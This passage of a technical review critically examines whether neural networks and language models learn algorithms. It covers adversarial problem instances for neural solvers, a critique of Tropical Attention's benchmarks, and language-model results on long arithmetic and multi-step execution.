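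With 20 cities, halving distances at random shortened every solver's tours on average. When a trained attacker chose which distances to halve, a neural solver called MatNet returned tours 0.6% longer than the original ones, and the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, returned tours 13% longer.

The nearest neighbour algorithm failed because it doesn't always find the shortest tour, even though the computer executed it exactly. A network that had learned it perfectly would fail in the same way. Failing an adversarial test therefore shows that a network doesn't compute the target function, but it may still have learned a different algorithm. Even exact methods can fail if they run out of time. When the task was to choose sets that cover as much weight as possible, the conventional solver CBC had half a second per problem. The attack reduced the weight it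 covered by 30%, although the best possible result could not have fallen.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, attacked networks that balance two or three objectives at once, such as two kinds of travel cost. They scored each set of compromises against that of a conventional solver. On problems drawn at random from three unfamiliar distributions, the networks were usually closer to the solver than on ordinary problems. On problems found by gradient search, they were farther from it, and one network fell 7.1% behind on a knapsack task with 100 items. Random out-of-distribution tests can therefore make a network look robust even when a search would find problems it handles badly.

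This study relaxed two of the requirements. Like the attack on POMO, it did not limit how far the changed problems could move from the originals. Its conventional solver was also only an approximate reference, and a retrained network beat it by 2.2% on one routing task. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training improved results on clustered maps and on larger ones, but these tests did not include a new attack on the retrained networks. The improvement is evidence of better out-of-distribution performance, but it is weaker evidence about whether a new attack would still find errors.

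### When is stability a virtue?

Some correct answers can move only a little when the input moves a little. If every number in a list changes by at most $\varepsilon$, then so does the minimum:

$$\big|\min_i x'_i-\min_i x_i\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The number that used to be smallest has risen by at most $\varepsilon$, so the new minimum is at most $\varepsilon$ above the old one. No number has fallen by more than $\varepsilon$, so the new minimum is also at most $\varepsilon$ below the old one. The same bound holds for every other rank. Turning the 1 into a 5 was a change of 4, and it moved the second smallest number by 2.

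For shortest paths the bound depends on the number of edges. If every edge length changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the length of a path with $k$ edges changes by at most $k\varepsilon$. The shortest distance $d$ therefore satisfies

$$|d'-d|\le k\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of edges on the old shortest path or the new one, whichever has more.

These bounds let us check a network's outputs without reference answers. If each entry in one list is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entry in another, but the network's outputs for the two minimums differ by more than $\varepsilon$, at least one output is wrong. Passing the check proves little, since a network that returned 3 for every list would also pass.

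Stability can also depend on the form of the answer. In the earlier three-node graph, the edges had lengths of 2 from A to B, 3 from B to C and 7 from A to C. If these become 3, 4 and 6, the shortest distance from A to C rises only from 5 to 6, but the shortest path now goes directly from A to C, so C's predecessor switches from B to A. A network that predicts distances should change its output only slightly, while one that predicts predecessors has to give a completely different answer for C. In the knapsack problem, stability depends on which numbers change. If a bag holds a weight of 10 and the only item weighs 10 and is worth 50, raising the item's value by 1 raises the best total by 1, but raising its weight by 1 drops the best total to 0 because the item no longer fits.

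Subset sum is unstable in the same way. Some subset of {3, 5} adds up to 8, but if the 5 becomes a 6, the possible sums are 3, 6 and 9, and the answer changes to no. Networks usually output a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as yes. With ordinary ReLU layers and softmax attention, the score is a continuous function of the input. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the correct answer is yes at exactly 5 and no at nearby numbers such as 5.001. But a score above 0.5 at 5 stays above 0.5 at numbers close enough to 5, so a network that is right at 5 must be wrong at those numbers.

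With whole numbers, a network can get both lists right. But to give the first a score of at least 0.9 and the second a score of at most 0.1, its output has to drop by at least 0.8 as the 5 becomes a 6. Training that makes the network smoother makes such a drop harder to produce. Hashemi and colleagues say that adversarial inputs probe stability and smoothness, but these properties help with finding a minimum and can hurt with subset sum.

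In practice, networks often keep the same prediction when the correct answer changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*, Hart, Renau and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read a list of item sizes and predict which of two simple packing rules will pack the items better. The networks were right about 95% of the time on unchanged lists. The researchers then changed each size by at most 1 and ran both rules again to find the new correct answer.

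In one dataset with 120 items per list, 500 random changes to each list that the network had classified correctly caused no errors on 875 of the nearly 2,000 lists. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most harmful changes found so far, then caused errors on a third of the 875. On 61% of the lists where the search succeeded, the only errors were cases where the better rule had changed and the network kept its old answer. On another 27%, the only errors were cases where the better rule stayed the same and the network wrongly switched. The rest had errors of both kinds. A test limited to changes that keep the correct answer the same would have missed the most common failure.

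For some transformers, researchers can prove that additional text won't change the output. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, call a transformer *overwhelmed* by a piece of text if its output stays the same whatever other text, up to a set length, comes after it. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how far the additional text could move the score of any possible output. If this limit is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, the top output can't change. They applied the method to a trained one-layer transformer, considering only reorderings of the additional text. For deeper networks the limits are too loose to be useful. An overwhelmed transformer would pass any test that requires its prediction to stay the same when the additional text changes, but it could not compute *parity*, which is whether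 a string contains an even number of ones. Flipping one digit in the additional text changes the correct answer but not the transformer's output, so the output must be wrong for one of the two strings.

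## What happened when all three tests were run on the same models?

Hashemi and colleagues ran the length, value and adversarial tests on two softmax transformers and on their own design, *Tropical Attention*, which replaces the weighted averages of softmax attention with maxima. They chose maxima partly for their stability, since if no number in a list changes by more than $\varepsilon$, neither does the list's maximum. Across eleven tasks, Tropical Attention scored best in 29 of the 33 comparisons. It is less clear whether any of the networks learned an algorithm, because in several of the comparisons, always giving the same answer would have scored as well or better.

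### Attention in max-plus arithmetic

*Max-plus (tropical) arithmetic* replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Many dynamic programs use only these two operations, sometimes with a minimum instead of the maximum. Hashemi and colleagues therefore expected attention built from these operations to suit such programs better than attention that takes a smooth average.

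The network starts with an ordinary linear layer. It then replaces negative numbers with zero, takes logarithms and subtracts a learned constant:

$$Z=\log(\mathrm{ReLU}(X))-\lambda.$$

The queries, keys and values come from max-plus matrix products. An ordinary matrix product multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, while this one adds the pairs and keeps the largest result. For the query of item $i$, with learned weights $W$,

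$$q_{id}=\max_j\,(Z_{ij}+W_{dj}).$$

To compare a query with a key, the network uses the *Hilbert metric*, which is the spread of the differences between their entries:

$$d_H(q,k)=\max_d\,(q_d-k_d)-\min_d\,(q_d-k_d).$$

The query (0, 2) and the key (1, 3) differ by −1 in both entries, so their distance is 0. With the key (1, 0), the differences are −1 and 2, so the distance is 3. A distance of 0 means the two vectors had the same proportions before the network took logarithms.

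Each item then receives the largest value after a deduction for distance:

$$c_i=\max_j\,\big(v_j-d_H(q_i,k_j)\big).$$

An exponential reverses the logarithm, and another ordinary linear layer produces the output.

Suppose three items lie at distances 0, 3 and 1 from the query and have values 2, 4 and 1. Subtracting each item's distance from its value gives 2, 1 and 0, and Tropical Attention returns the maximum, 2. Softmax with the negative distances as scores would give an average of 1.81. If the list gains 1,000 more items at distance 5 with value 0, the maximum is still 2, but the softmax average falls to 0.31. Tropical Attention therefore avoids dispersion, but an item with a large enough value can determine the result even if it matches the query poorly. For example, if the second item's value were 6, the result would be 3. A longer list is more likely to contain such an item.

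### What the simulation theorem covers

Hashemi and colleagues proved that Tropical Attention can carry out max-plus dynamic programs of the form

$$d_v(t+1)=\max_{u:(u,v)\in E}\,\big(w_{uv}+d_u(t)\big),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $w_{uv}$ the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$. Flipping the signs turns this into a shortest-path calculation. In the three-node graph with edges of length 2, 3 and 7, node C compares −7 for its direct edge with −2 − 3 = −5 for the route through B. The maximum is −5, so the shortest distance is 5.

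The theorem covers any graph with $N$ nodes and no directed cycles, and any number of rounds $T$. It guarantees that some network with $T$ layers and $N$ heads per layer reproduces every round exactly, so simulating the program doesn't require an enormous network. The proof gives each node its own head, chooses the keys so that the head ignores every node without an edge leading to that head's node, and builds the edge weights into the values.

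The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also fixes the graph and its edge weights before constructing the network, so different graphs may need different networks. The construction needs 16 heads for a graph with 16 nodes, but the networks in the experiments had one layer and two heads. On their conference slides, Hashemi and colleagues argue that a shallow network is enough because it can obtain the *tropical transitive closure*, the table of best values over paths of every length, in one step. The weights could store that table for a single known graph, but the network would have to compute it for a new one.

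The corollary that extends the result to layered max-plus circuits applies the circuit to the logarithms of the inputs, which causes a problem for tasks that add numbers. Adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, so a path with edges of length 2 and 3 would come out as 6 instead of 5. To get 5, the surrounding layers would have to do the addition themselves or supply $e^2$ and $e^3$ in place of 2 and 3. ReLU layers can approximate an exponential within the training range, but outside it they continue in a straight line. Tasks that only compare numbers are unaffected, because logarithms preserve order.

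*Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) proves that every max-plus circuit needs exponentially many operations to find the heaviest directed spanning tree of a graph, even if it can also multiply by positive constants. Ordinary algorithms solve this problem quickly by using subtraction. A network that can efficiently simulate max-plus circuits therefore can't necessarily do the same for every efficient algorithm. The complete network might still succeed, because the ordinary layers around Tropical Attention can also subtract.

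### How far does the stability guarantee extend?

In the published abstract, Hashemi and colleagues describe reasoning in Tropical Attention as *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the input can't produce a larger change in the output. This holds for max-plus matrix products, but a complete attention head also subtracts keys from queries. If every logarithm entering a head changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the two terms of the Hilbert metric can each change by $2\varepsilon$ and the value by $\varepsilon$. The output can therefore change by up to $5\varepsilon$, which is still bounded but is more than the $\varepsilon$ that 1-Lipschitz allows.

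The steps before and after the head have no such limit. Before the head, raising a number from 0.01 to 0.02 moves its logarithm by 0.69, as much as raising it from 10 to 20. After the head, the exponential doubles its output when its input rises by 0.69. The linear layers can also enlarge a change by any factor they learn in training. The guarantee is therefore a reason to expect the trained network to be stable, but it doesn't prove that it is. Stability is also not always desirable, since the correct answer to a subset-sum problem can switch from yes to no when one number changes by 1.

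### One layer, eight numbers and eleven tasks

Hashemi and colleagues compared three kinds of network that differed only in their attention, which was standard softmax, softmax with adaptive temperature, or Tropical Attention. Each network had one layer, two heads and a width of 64, and was trained separately for each task on 100,000 examples of length 8. They tested length generalization with 64 items, or with 16 nodes for the two graph tasks. Training lasted 100 passes through the data, or 1,000 for bin packing and balanced partition. For the non-graph tasks, it took about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

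The tasks include subset sum and knapsack, for which no fast exact algorithm is known when the numbers can be arbitrarily large. A single attention layer compares each pair of items once, so its computation grows only with the square of the list's length. If such a network solved one of these problems correctly for every list, whatever the list's length or the size of its integers, it would be a fast algorithm for a problem that most computer scientists think has none. But when the integers stay within a fixed range such as −5 to 5, an ordinary dynamic program solves subset sum quickly, and the network could in principle have learned something similar.

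For the five tasks in the first version that require labels, Hashemi and colleagues reported the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. The table gives the score for Tropical Attention, followed in brackets by that of the better of the two softmax networks.

| Task | Longer inputs | New values | Perturbed inputs |
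|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (which points lie on the outer boundary?) | 95% (49%) | 34% (21%) | 98% (93%) |
| $k$-th smallest number | 68% (17%) | 44% (0%) | 50% (22%) |
| Connected components | 71% (52%) | 85% (82%) | 25% (31%) |
| Subset sum | 80% (30%) | 72% (38%) | 85% (3%) |
| 3SUM | 82% (81%) | 25% (30%) | 66% (62%) |

The other six tasks had numerical answers and were scored by mean squared error. For knapsack with indivisible items, Tropical Attention had errors of 24, 23 and 27 on the three tests, compared with 41, 32 and 92 for the standard transformer. Tropical Attention did worse than adaptive softmax in four of the 33 comparisons: perturbed graphs in the components task, and larger numbers in 3SUM, balanced partition and Floyd-Warshall. The errors in the last two were close, at 5.80 against 5.35 and 59.4 against 58.2.

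Every network did poorly on Floyd-Warshall. In the value test, copying edge lengths from the input would give the right distance between any two joined nodes, but the lowest squared error was 58.2, so even the best network was off by more than 7 on a typical pair.

The results tables contain no in-distribution scores, although the definition of generalization compares the two risks. A score of 50% on perturbed lists could therefore be a sharp fall or no fall at all. Each entry is also a single figure with no spread across seeds. In the breadth-first search experiments, networks that differed only in their seed ranged from perfect to badly wrong on the same test. Without the spread, the one-point gap between the networks on long 3SUM lists is not evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 95% and 49% on convex hulls probably is.

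### Scores that a constant answer would match

In 3SUM, the numbers run from −20 to 20 and the targets from −75 to 75. Three numbers can only add up to targets from −60 to 60, which are 121 of the 151 possible targets, or 80%. Three numbers from a random list of 64 can make nearly all of those sums, so always answering "yes" would score just under 80%. The three networks scored 80%, 81% and 82%.

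The exact comparison depends on how Hashemi and colleagues computed the F1 score. If they counted yes and no answers alike, the score equals ordinary accuracy, and a network that always answered yes would score just under 80%. If they counted only the yes answers, that same network would score about 87% and beat all three tested networks. Either way, the scores give little reason to think that any of the three was checking triples of numbers.

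However, the networks can't have reached 80% by repeating the most common training answer, because only about a quarter of random eight-number lists contain a suitable triple. They must have answered yes more often on longer lists. That trend is sensible, but a network could follow it without finding any triples.

In the value test for 3SUM, by contrast, most correct answers are no. When numbers run from −375 to 375, about 6% of eight-number lists contain a triple that reaches the target, so always answering no would be right about 94% of the time. The networks scored between 25% and 30%. That is far worse than always answering no if the score is accuracy, but somewhat better than always answering yes if it counts only yes answers.

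For subset sum, on either reading, always answering yes would score close to 100% on long lists, higher than Tropical Attention (80%), adaptive softmax (30%) or standard softmax (18%). Since nearly all the correct answers are yes, these networks' scores mostly reflect how often each one said yes. Hashemi and colleagues don't mention balancing the yes and no answers.

Constant predictions also do well on three of the numerical tasks at length 64. In *balanced partition*, the network divides a list into two groups with sums as close as possible and gives the difference between them. With 64 numbers between 1 and 10, the difference is almost always 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. In *coin change*, the network finds the fewest coins that make up an amount between 10 and 20. A list of 64 coins worth 1 to 10 nearly always contains every denomination, so the answer is one coin for an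 amount of 10 and two for any other amount. In *bin packing*, the network gives the number of bins that a simple packing rule uses. The sizes of the 64 items total about 352, and with capacities from 10 to 30 the items need about 20 bins on average.

| Task, length 64 | Constant answer | Squared error of the constant | Tropical Attention | Better softmax network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.19 |
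| Coin change | 2 | about 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Bin packing | 20 | about 50 | 95 | 130 |

This comparison is partly unfair to the networks. Someone who picks 20 as the constant for bin packing knows what the long lists look like, while the networks had only ever packed eight items. A network that does worse than the constant may still have learned something, but a score no better than the constant's isn't evidence that it learned the algorithm.

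In balanced partition, the differences are mostly 0 or 1 in the eight-number training lists too, so a network could have learned to answer 0.5 during training and kept doing so. On long lists, the softmax networks drifted away from that answer and Tropical Attention did not. Tropical Attention was therefore more stable, but a network can be this stable without being able to partition numbers.

Later, Hashemi and colleagues turned balanced partition into a yes-or-no question about whether a list can be split into two groups with equal sums. For long lists, this amounts to asking whether the total is even. About half the answers are then yes, so accuracy well above chance would be informative.

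Finding the $k$-th smallest number is harder to pass with a constant answer. At length 64, each value from 1 to 10 appears about six times, and a network that marked every position would score about 18%. Adaptive softmax scored 17% and Tropical Attention 68%. A network could still use a shortcut, because long lists contain many small numbers. If $k$ is 2, 99% of the lists contain at least two 1s, so a network could pass by marking the 1s. That shortcut doesn't work in the value test, where the smallest possible number is 11. Tropical Attention scored 44% on that test and both softmax networks scored zero, which is better evidence than the length result that Tropical Attention was comparing numbers.

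### Perturbations that leave the training range

Hashemi and colleagues perturbed about half the numbers in each input with random integers rather than searching for harmful changes. Random changes can miss the hard, model-specific cases that Geisler and colleagues designed their attacks to find.

The random integers also came from wide ranges in several tasks. If the perturbation adds the integer to the original number, many of the perturbed numbers lie outside the training range.

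| Task | Training values | Random integer | Perturbed numbers outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, balanced partition, bin packing | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30 | all |
| Subset sum | −5 to 5 | 10 to 30 | more than 99% |
| 3SUM | −20 to 20 | 40 to 60 | more than 99% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 1 to 15 | 1 to 10 | 37% |
| $k$-th smallest, coin change, fractional knapsack | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 30% |
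| Convex hull | 0 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 27% |

For the tasks in the first three rows, the adversarial test is a second value test in which about half the numbers are new. In knapsack and subset sum, the new numbers can be larger than any in the value test. For example, perturbed knapsack values reach 40, while the value test stops at 21. In bin packing, an item can grow to 40, but no bin in training holds more than 30, so some items won't fit in any bin unless the capacity also changes.

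A failure on these inputs could come from unfamiliar numbers or from sensitivity to small changes, and the scores can't show which. The tasks with smaller integers come closer to a test of stability, but a change of up to 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 is still large.

### Which answers counted as correct?

For seven of the eleven tasks, the appendix to the first version describes computing the answer from the "clean" or "pristine" data. That could refer to the training examples, which contain no perturbations, or it could mean that Hashemi and colleagues kept the original answer after they perturbed an input. The README in their code repository does not make clear which they meant.

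Keeping the original answers would mark an exact algorithm wrong whenever a perturbation changed the solution. For example, a bag with a capacity of 10 can hold two items that each weigh 5 and are worth 5 and 4, for a total value of 9. If the first item's value rises from 5 to 25, the best total becomes 29. An exact solver that returned 29 would have a squared error of 400 against the old answer, while a network that ignored the change and still returned 9 would have an error of zero.

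Such a test would measure how well a network recovers the original answer from noisy data, which is different from solving the problem in the input. Recovering the original answer is a reasonable goal when a sensor gives faulty readings, and the published version does describe the test as a test of noise.

The choice of labels matters most for subset sum, where Tropical Attention had its largest lead, scoring 85% against 2% for standard softmax and 3% for adaptive softmax. Roughly four in five of the unperturbed lists have a subset that reaches the target. If the labels were kept from those lists, a model that always answered yes would score roughly 80% if the measure is accuracy, or 90% if it counts only yes answers, so 85% would be unremarkable. If the labels were recomputed after the perturbation, fewer would be yes, because large positive numbers seldom help to reach a target of 10 or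 less, and 85% would be a stronger result.

The softmax scores are odd whether they measure overall accuracy or count only yes answers. If the standard transformer's 2% is its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, reversing all its answers would make it 98% accurate, well ahead of Tropical Attention. If the score counts only yes answers, the softmax networks almost never output yes for lists where yes was correct. Tropical Attention's large lead may then come mostly from its bias toward yes and the softmax networks' bias toward no.

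The convex hull result suggests that the answers were recomputed after the points were moved, at least for this task. Moving half the coordinates by up to 5 in a square with sides of 10 would often change which points lie on the hull's boundary. A network could hardly score 98% on the moved points if the labels were still those of the original points. The appendix does not mention clean data for this task.

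### Do the three tests come apart?

The most convincing evidence that the tests differ also comes from the convex hull task. Tropical Attention scored 95% with 64 points and 98% with perturbed points, but 34% in the value test. Training coordinates ran from 0 to 10 and the value test used 11 to 21, so every problem in that test is a training problem with all its points moved by 11 along both axes. Moving all the points together doesn't change which of them lie on the boundary. An exact method would therefore have scored the same as before, so the network must have relied on the points' absolute positions.

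Marking every point as on the boundary would score about 80% in the value test, because on average about five of eight random points in a square lie on the boundary. With 64 points, most of which are in the interior, the same answer would score only about 30%. The network therefore did much better than this constant answer on longer inputs, where it scored 95%, but much worse on shifted inputs, where it scored 34%.

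The logarithm may explain part of this, because it makes Tropical Attention insensitive to multiplying all the inputs by a factor but not to adding 11 to them. Adding 11 to 1 and 2 shrinks the gap between their logarithms from 0.69 to 0.08, so numbers that were easy to tell apart in training become harder to distinguish. The same effect applies to finding the $k$-th smallest of several numbers between 11 and 21.

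The connected components task shows the opposite pattern, with 85% in the value test and 25% on perturbed graphs, but these figures are much harder to interpret. The value test raised the probability of an edge from 0.001 in training to 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, about 95% of random eight-node graphs have no edges, so the training data contained few examples of connected nodes and even fewer of nodes connected through a third node.

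The perturbed graphs have a more basic fault. If each possible edge was flipped (added if absent, removed if present) with probability one half, the result is a completely random graph that retains no information about the original. If the correct answers came from the original graph, as the appendix suggests, no method could work them out. If they came from the new graph, more than 90% of the graphs would have every node connected to every other, and always answering "connected" would be almost perfectly accurate. In either case, the 25% figure is weak evidence about whether the network is stable under small changes. In the later version of the task, Hashemi and colleagues used graphs with community structure, meaning groups of closely linked nodes.

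The task itself can also make tests overlap. In bin packing, a longer list can push the answer outside the training range even when the numbers in the list stay within it. Eight items never need more than eight bins, while 64 items may need more than 30. The length test therefore also tests whether the output layer can produce numbers it never produced in training. This may be why bin packing had the largest gap of any task between Tropical Attention's squared error on the value test (0.20) and on the length test (95).

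Running totals inside the computation also grow with length. The positive numbers in a subset-sum list add up to about 11 on average when the list has eight items and about 87 when it has 64. Finding a maximum doesn't have this problem, because the maximum of a longer list is still within the original range.

### The case for Tropical Attention

Many of these faults affect the three networks equally. The networks had the same depth, width, number of heads and training data, and Hashemi and colleagues trained none of them on out-of-distribution examples. An unbalanced test set or an unusually wide perturbation can make every score hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why one kind of attention repeatedly scores higher. The theory also predicted an advantage for maxima in tasks that depend on selecting an item, and two of the largest differences are in such tasks: 95% against 49% for longer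 convex hull problems, and 44% against zero for the $k$-th smallest of unfamiliar numbers. These results are good evidence that max-plus attention generalizes better than softmax on such tasks.

The results are weaker evidence for the larger conclusion that these networks "learn the underlying structure of the combinatorial algorithm". Hashemi and colleagues themselves asked for a model that excels at all three tests, but Tropical Attention's lowest scores on the five labelling tasks were 34%, 44%, 25%, 72% and 25%. It came closest to passing all three tests on subset sum, though always answering yes would have scored higher on that task's length test.

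They also offer the networks' attention patterns as evidence. They trained networks on lists of eight items and plotted the attention for lists of up to 1,024. The softmax patterns faded as the lists grew, while the Tropical Attention patterns for knapsack and for the $k$-th smallest number stayed sharp. They say the unchanged knapsack pattern strongly suggests that the network learned the structure of the problem. But the sharpness is partly due to the design, because an operation that takes a maximum picks out one item at any length, whether or not it is the right one. The plots would be more persuasive with a count of how often the chosen item was correct, or an experiment that changed the chosen item and checked that the answer changed with it.

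In the first version, Hashemi and colleagues list as limitations that all eleven tasks are synthetic, that they had not yet applied the method to language or images, and that the max-plus operations and the Hilbert metric could make larger networks slow or heavy on memory. They addressed some of these limitations in later work. The conference slides include the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks with text, images and nested arithmetic, and the published abstract reports faster inference than the softmax-based baselines and fewer parameters than the recurrent ones.

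## How do large language models do on these tests?

In the earlier experiments, researchers generated the training examples themselves, so they knew which lengths and values were new to the network. Large language models learn from vast collections of text that their developers rarely publish, so researchers must justify any claim that a test input is unseen. Tokenizers also split numbers into tokens, often of one to three digits each, so a larger number can be a longer input.

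Language models can also work through steps before they answer, so researchers can give them the same test under three conditions. A model can *answer at once*, without writing any steps first. It can *reason in text*, writing out steps that it can read back before it answers. Or it can *use tools*, writing a program that a computer runs. A model's score under one condition may poorly predict its scores under the others.

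### What counts as unseen?

There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a model's training text probably contains them all. There are about $8\times10^{39}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certainly new, and a lookup table of whole problems can't explain correct answers. But the length may not be new, because the training text may contain many other 20-digit products.

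Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, concluded that fully out-of-distribution inputs are hard to construct for models trained on internet-scale data, so they fine-tuned a model on chosen problem sizes and tested it on others. Their benchmark turns the 30 CLRS algorithms into text. For insertion sort, the model receives a list and writes out the list after each insertion, followed by the final sorted list. An answer counts as correct only if the final list is exactly right.

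Gemma 2B, trained on all 30 algorithms, barely extrapolated to larger problems. Random position values helped, but the benefit faded quickly as the problems grew. On the original version of the benchmark, graph neural networks had handled inputs four times as large as those they were trained on. Markeeva and colleagues suspected the language model was at a disadvantage because it had to write its output one token at a time.

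Some of the failures had little to do with the algorithm. In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on problems of sizes 4 to 8 and 12. When they tested it on the new sizes 10 and 14, it often gave an answer with the wrong number of elements. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

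### Where the attention goes on longer inputs

*Attend or Perish* (2025) introduced six tasks whose inputs can vary in length, value range or symbols. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with text split into one token per character. The table shows its accuracy on four of the tasks when the inputs became longer.

| Task | Training inputs | Accuracy | Longer inputs | Accuracy |
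|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 1–4 digits | 97% | 5–10 digits | 2% |
| Multiplying two numbers | 1–3 digits | 86% | 4–6 digits | 0% |
| Reversing a string | 1–10 characters | 96% | longer strings | 54% |
| Tracking two one-bit registers | 10 commands | 100% | 11–100 commands | 99% |

Writing out partial products was not enough to make the model generalize in multiplication. In the register task, the model read a series of commands to write, flip or ignore a bit and then gave the final value of one register. The same architecture trained without Llama's pretraining scored 50% on the longer inputs, the same as guessing.

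For each token of the answer, the researchers measured the share of the model's attention, combined across all layers, that went to the earlier tokens a correct method would need. The share fell on out-of-distribution inputs. In string reversal it averaged 4.6% for correct answers and 2.4% for wrong ones, which fits the idea that longer inputs spread attention too thinly. Even 4.6% is small, so the measure is useful only for comparisons. In the register task the pattern reversed, with 19% for correct answers and 38% for wrong ones, although the model made very few errors there. The researchers also point out that attending to irrelevant tokens does no harm if those tokens barely change the result.

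### Adding and multiplying long numbers

In February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues reported in *AI-rithmetic* that leading models were unreliable at addition. They asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. This instruction rules out visible steps, but a reasoning model may still work in hidden text first. Accuracy dropped well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

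Most errors were of two kinds. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by a few places. In a *close carry* error, it carries a 1 when a column adds to only 9, or fails to carry when the column adds to 10. Together these accounted for 92% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% by GPT-5. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so some misalignments probably came from leftover groups of one or two digits.

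Close carry errors looked more like independent random slips, which add up over a long sum just as small errors per round do over a long graph search. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 and a 1,000-digit sum about 200. With an error rate of 1% per close carry, a model would get 86% of the shorter sums right but only 13% of the longer ones. A model that fails on long inputs in this way may have the right rule and apply it with occasional slips, as people do.

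Newer models do much better when they reason in text. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models in October 2026 on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The three strongest models got every product right, and all their errors were on the 40 longest sums.

| Model | Correct answers out of 220 | Errors on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits |
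|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 13 |

The models can't have achieved these scores by looking up memorized products. The scores also make the February results outdated, although the two studies used different instructions. They don't establish perfect multiplication, because getting all 20 answers right at one length is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

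Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 problems right. They failed mostly because they reached the limit of 32,768 output tokens, so their failures are better evidence of how much they write than of whether they have learned the rule. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 problems right without written reasoning and 3 with it.

### Carrying out many steps

A model can fail a long problem because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake in carrying them out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two causes by supplying the procedure, so the models only had to carry it out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a series of words, and the model had to keep a running total of the words' numbers.

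The researchers counted how many steps a model could complete before its chance of getting every step right fell below 50%. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it answered immediately, while R1, its version that reasons in text, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors are independent, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps correctly implies about one error per 3,000 steps. The figures show how much written reasoning can help, but they don't measure the limits of current models, since all four models date from 2025 or earlier.

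In models that answered at once, earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes at step 100 than it did after a correct history of the same length. The breadth-first search networks had a similar weakness when errors built up in their hidden state. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned in text.

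In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) also gave models the procedure, as a list of arithmetic steps in which later steps could refer back to earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Some models answered before they had finished the procedure, and others gave no answer. These figures are averages over several models, so the best model may have scored well above 20% on the longest procedures.

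A wrong final answer can also come from a computation that was mostly right. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how well models count the items in long lists. Beyond a certain length, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count in 9 of 56 replies, but the last digit was correct in 49. In 32 of the 47 wrong replies, the count was exactly 100 too low. The model reasoned in text before answering, and it apparently kept track of the units but lost a hundred along the way. Scoring only exact answers would not distinguish these errors from guesses.

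### What written steps can and cannot guarantee

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can compute only functions in a class called $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Circuits can compute these functions with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that can output the majority value of their inputs. The number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Theorems show that written steps remove this limit, because a transformer that writes enough of them can simulate any computer program. But the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that a model would learn them from short examples.

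Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, asked which problems a transformer can learn from short step-by-step solutions and then solve at greater lengths. They proved that with a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, this generalization is guaranteed only for problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. The proof assumes an idealized learner that picks a simple transformer fitting every training example up to some length, which is not how developers train real models.

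The theorem doesn't conflict with the perfect scores on long products, because multiplication is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, as are addition and sorting. Computer scientists believe that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ excludes other problems, such as evaluating a nested logical formula and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

The difficulty comes from copying text that contains repeated symbols and from finding the most recent value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer can handle both, and learn to simulate any program at new lengths, if the set of symbols can grow with the problem and the written steps have the right form.

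They first gave every item its own label, which they call a *signpost*, so that repeated symbols no longer look alike. They also recorded each change together with the old value. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the recorded changes are 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. Two changes are to 1 and one is to 0, so the current value must be 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the last one.

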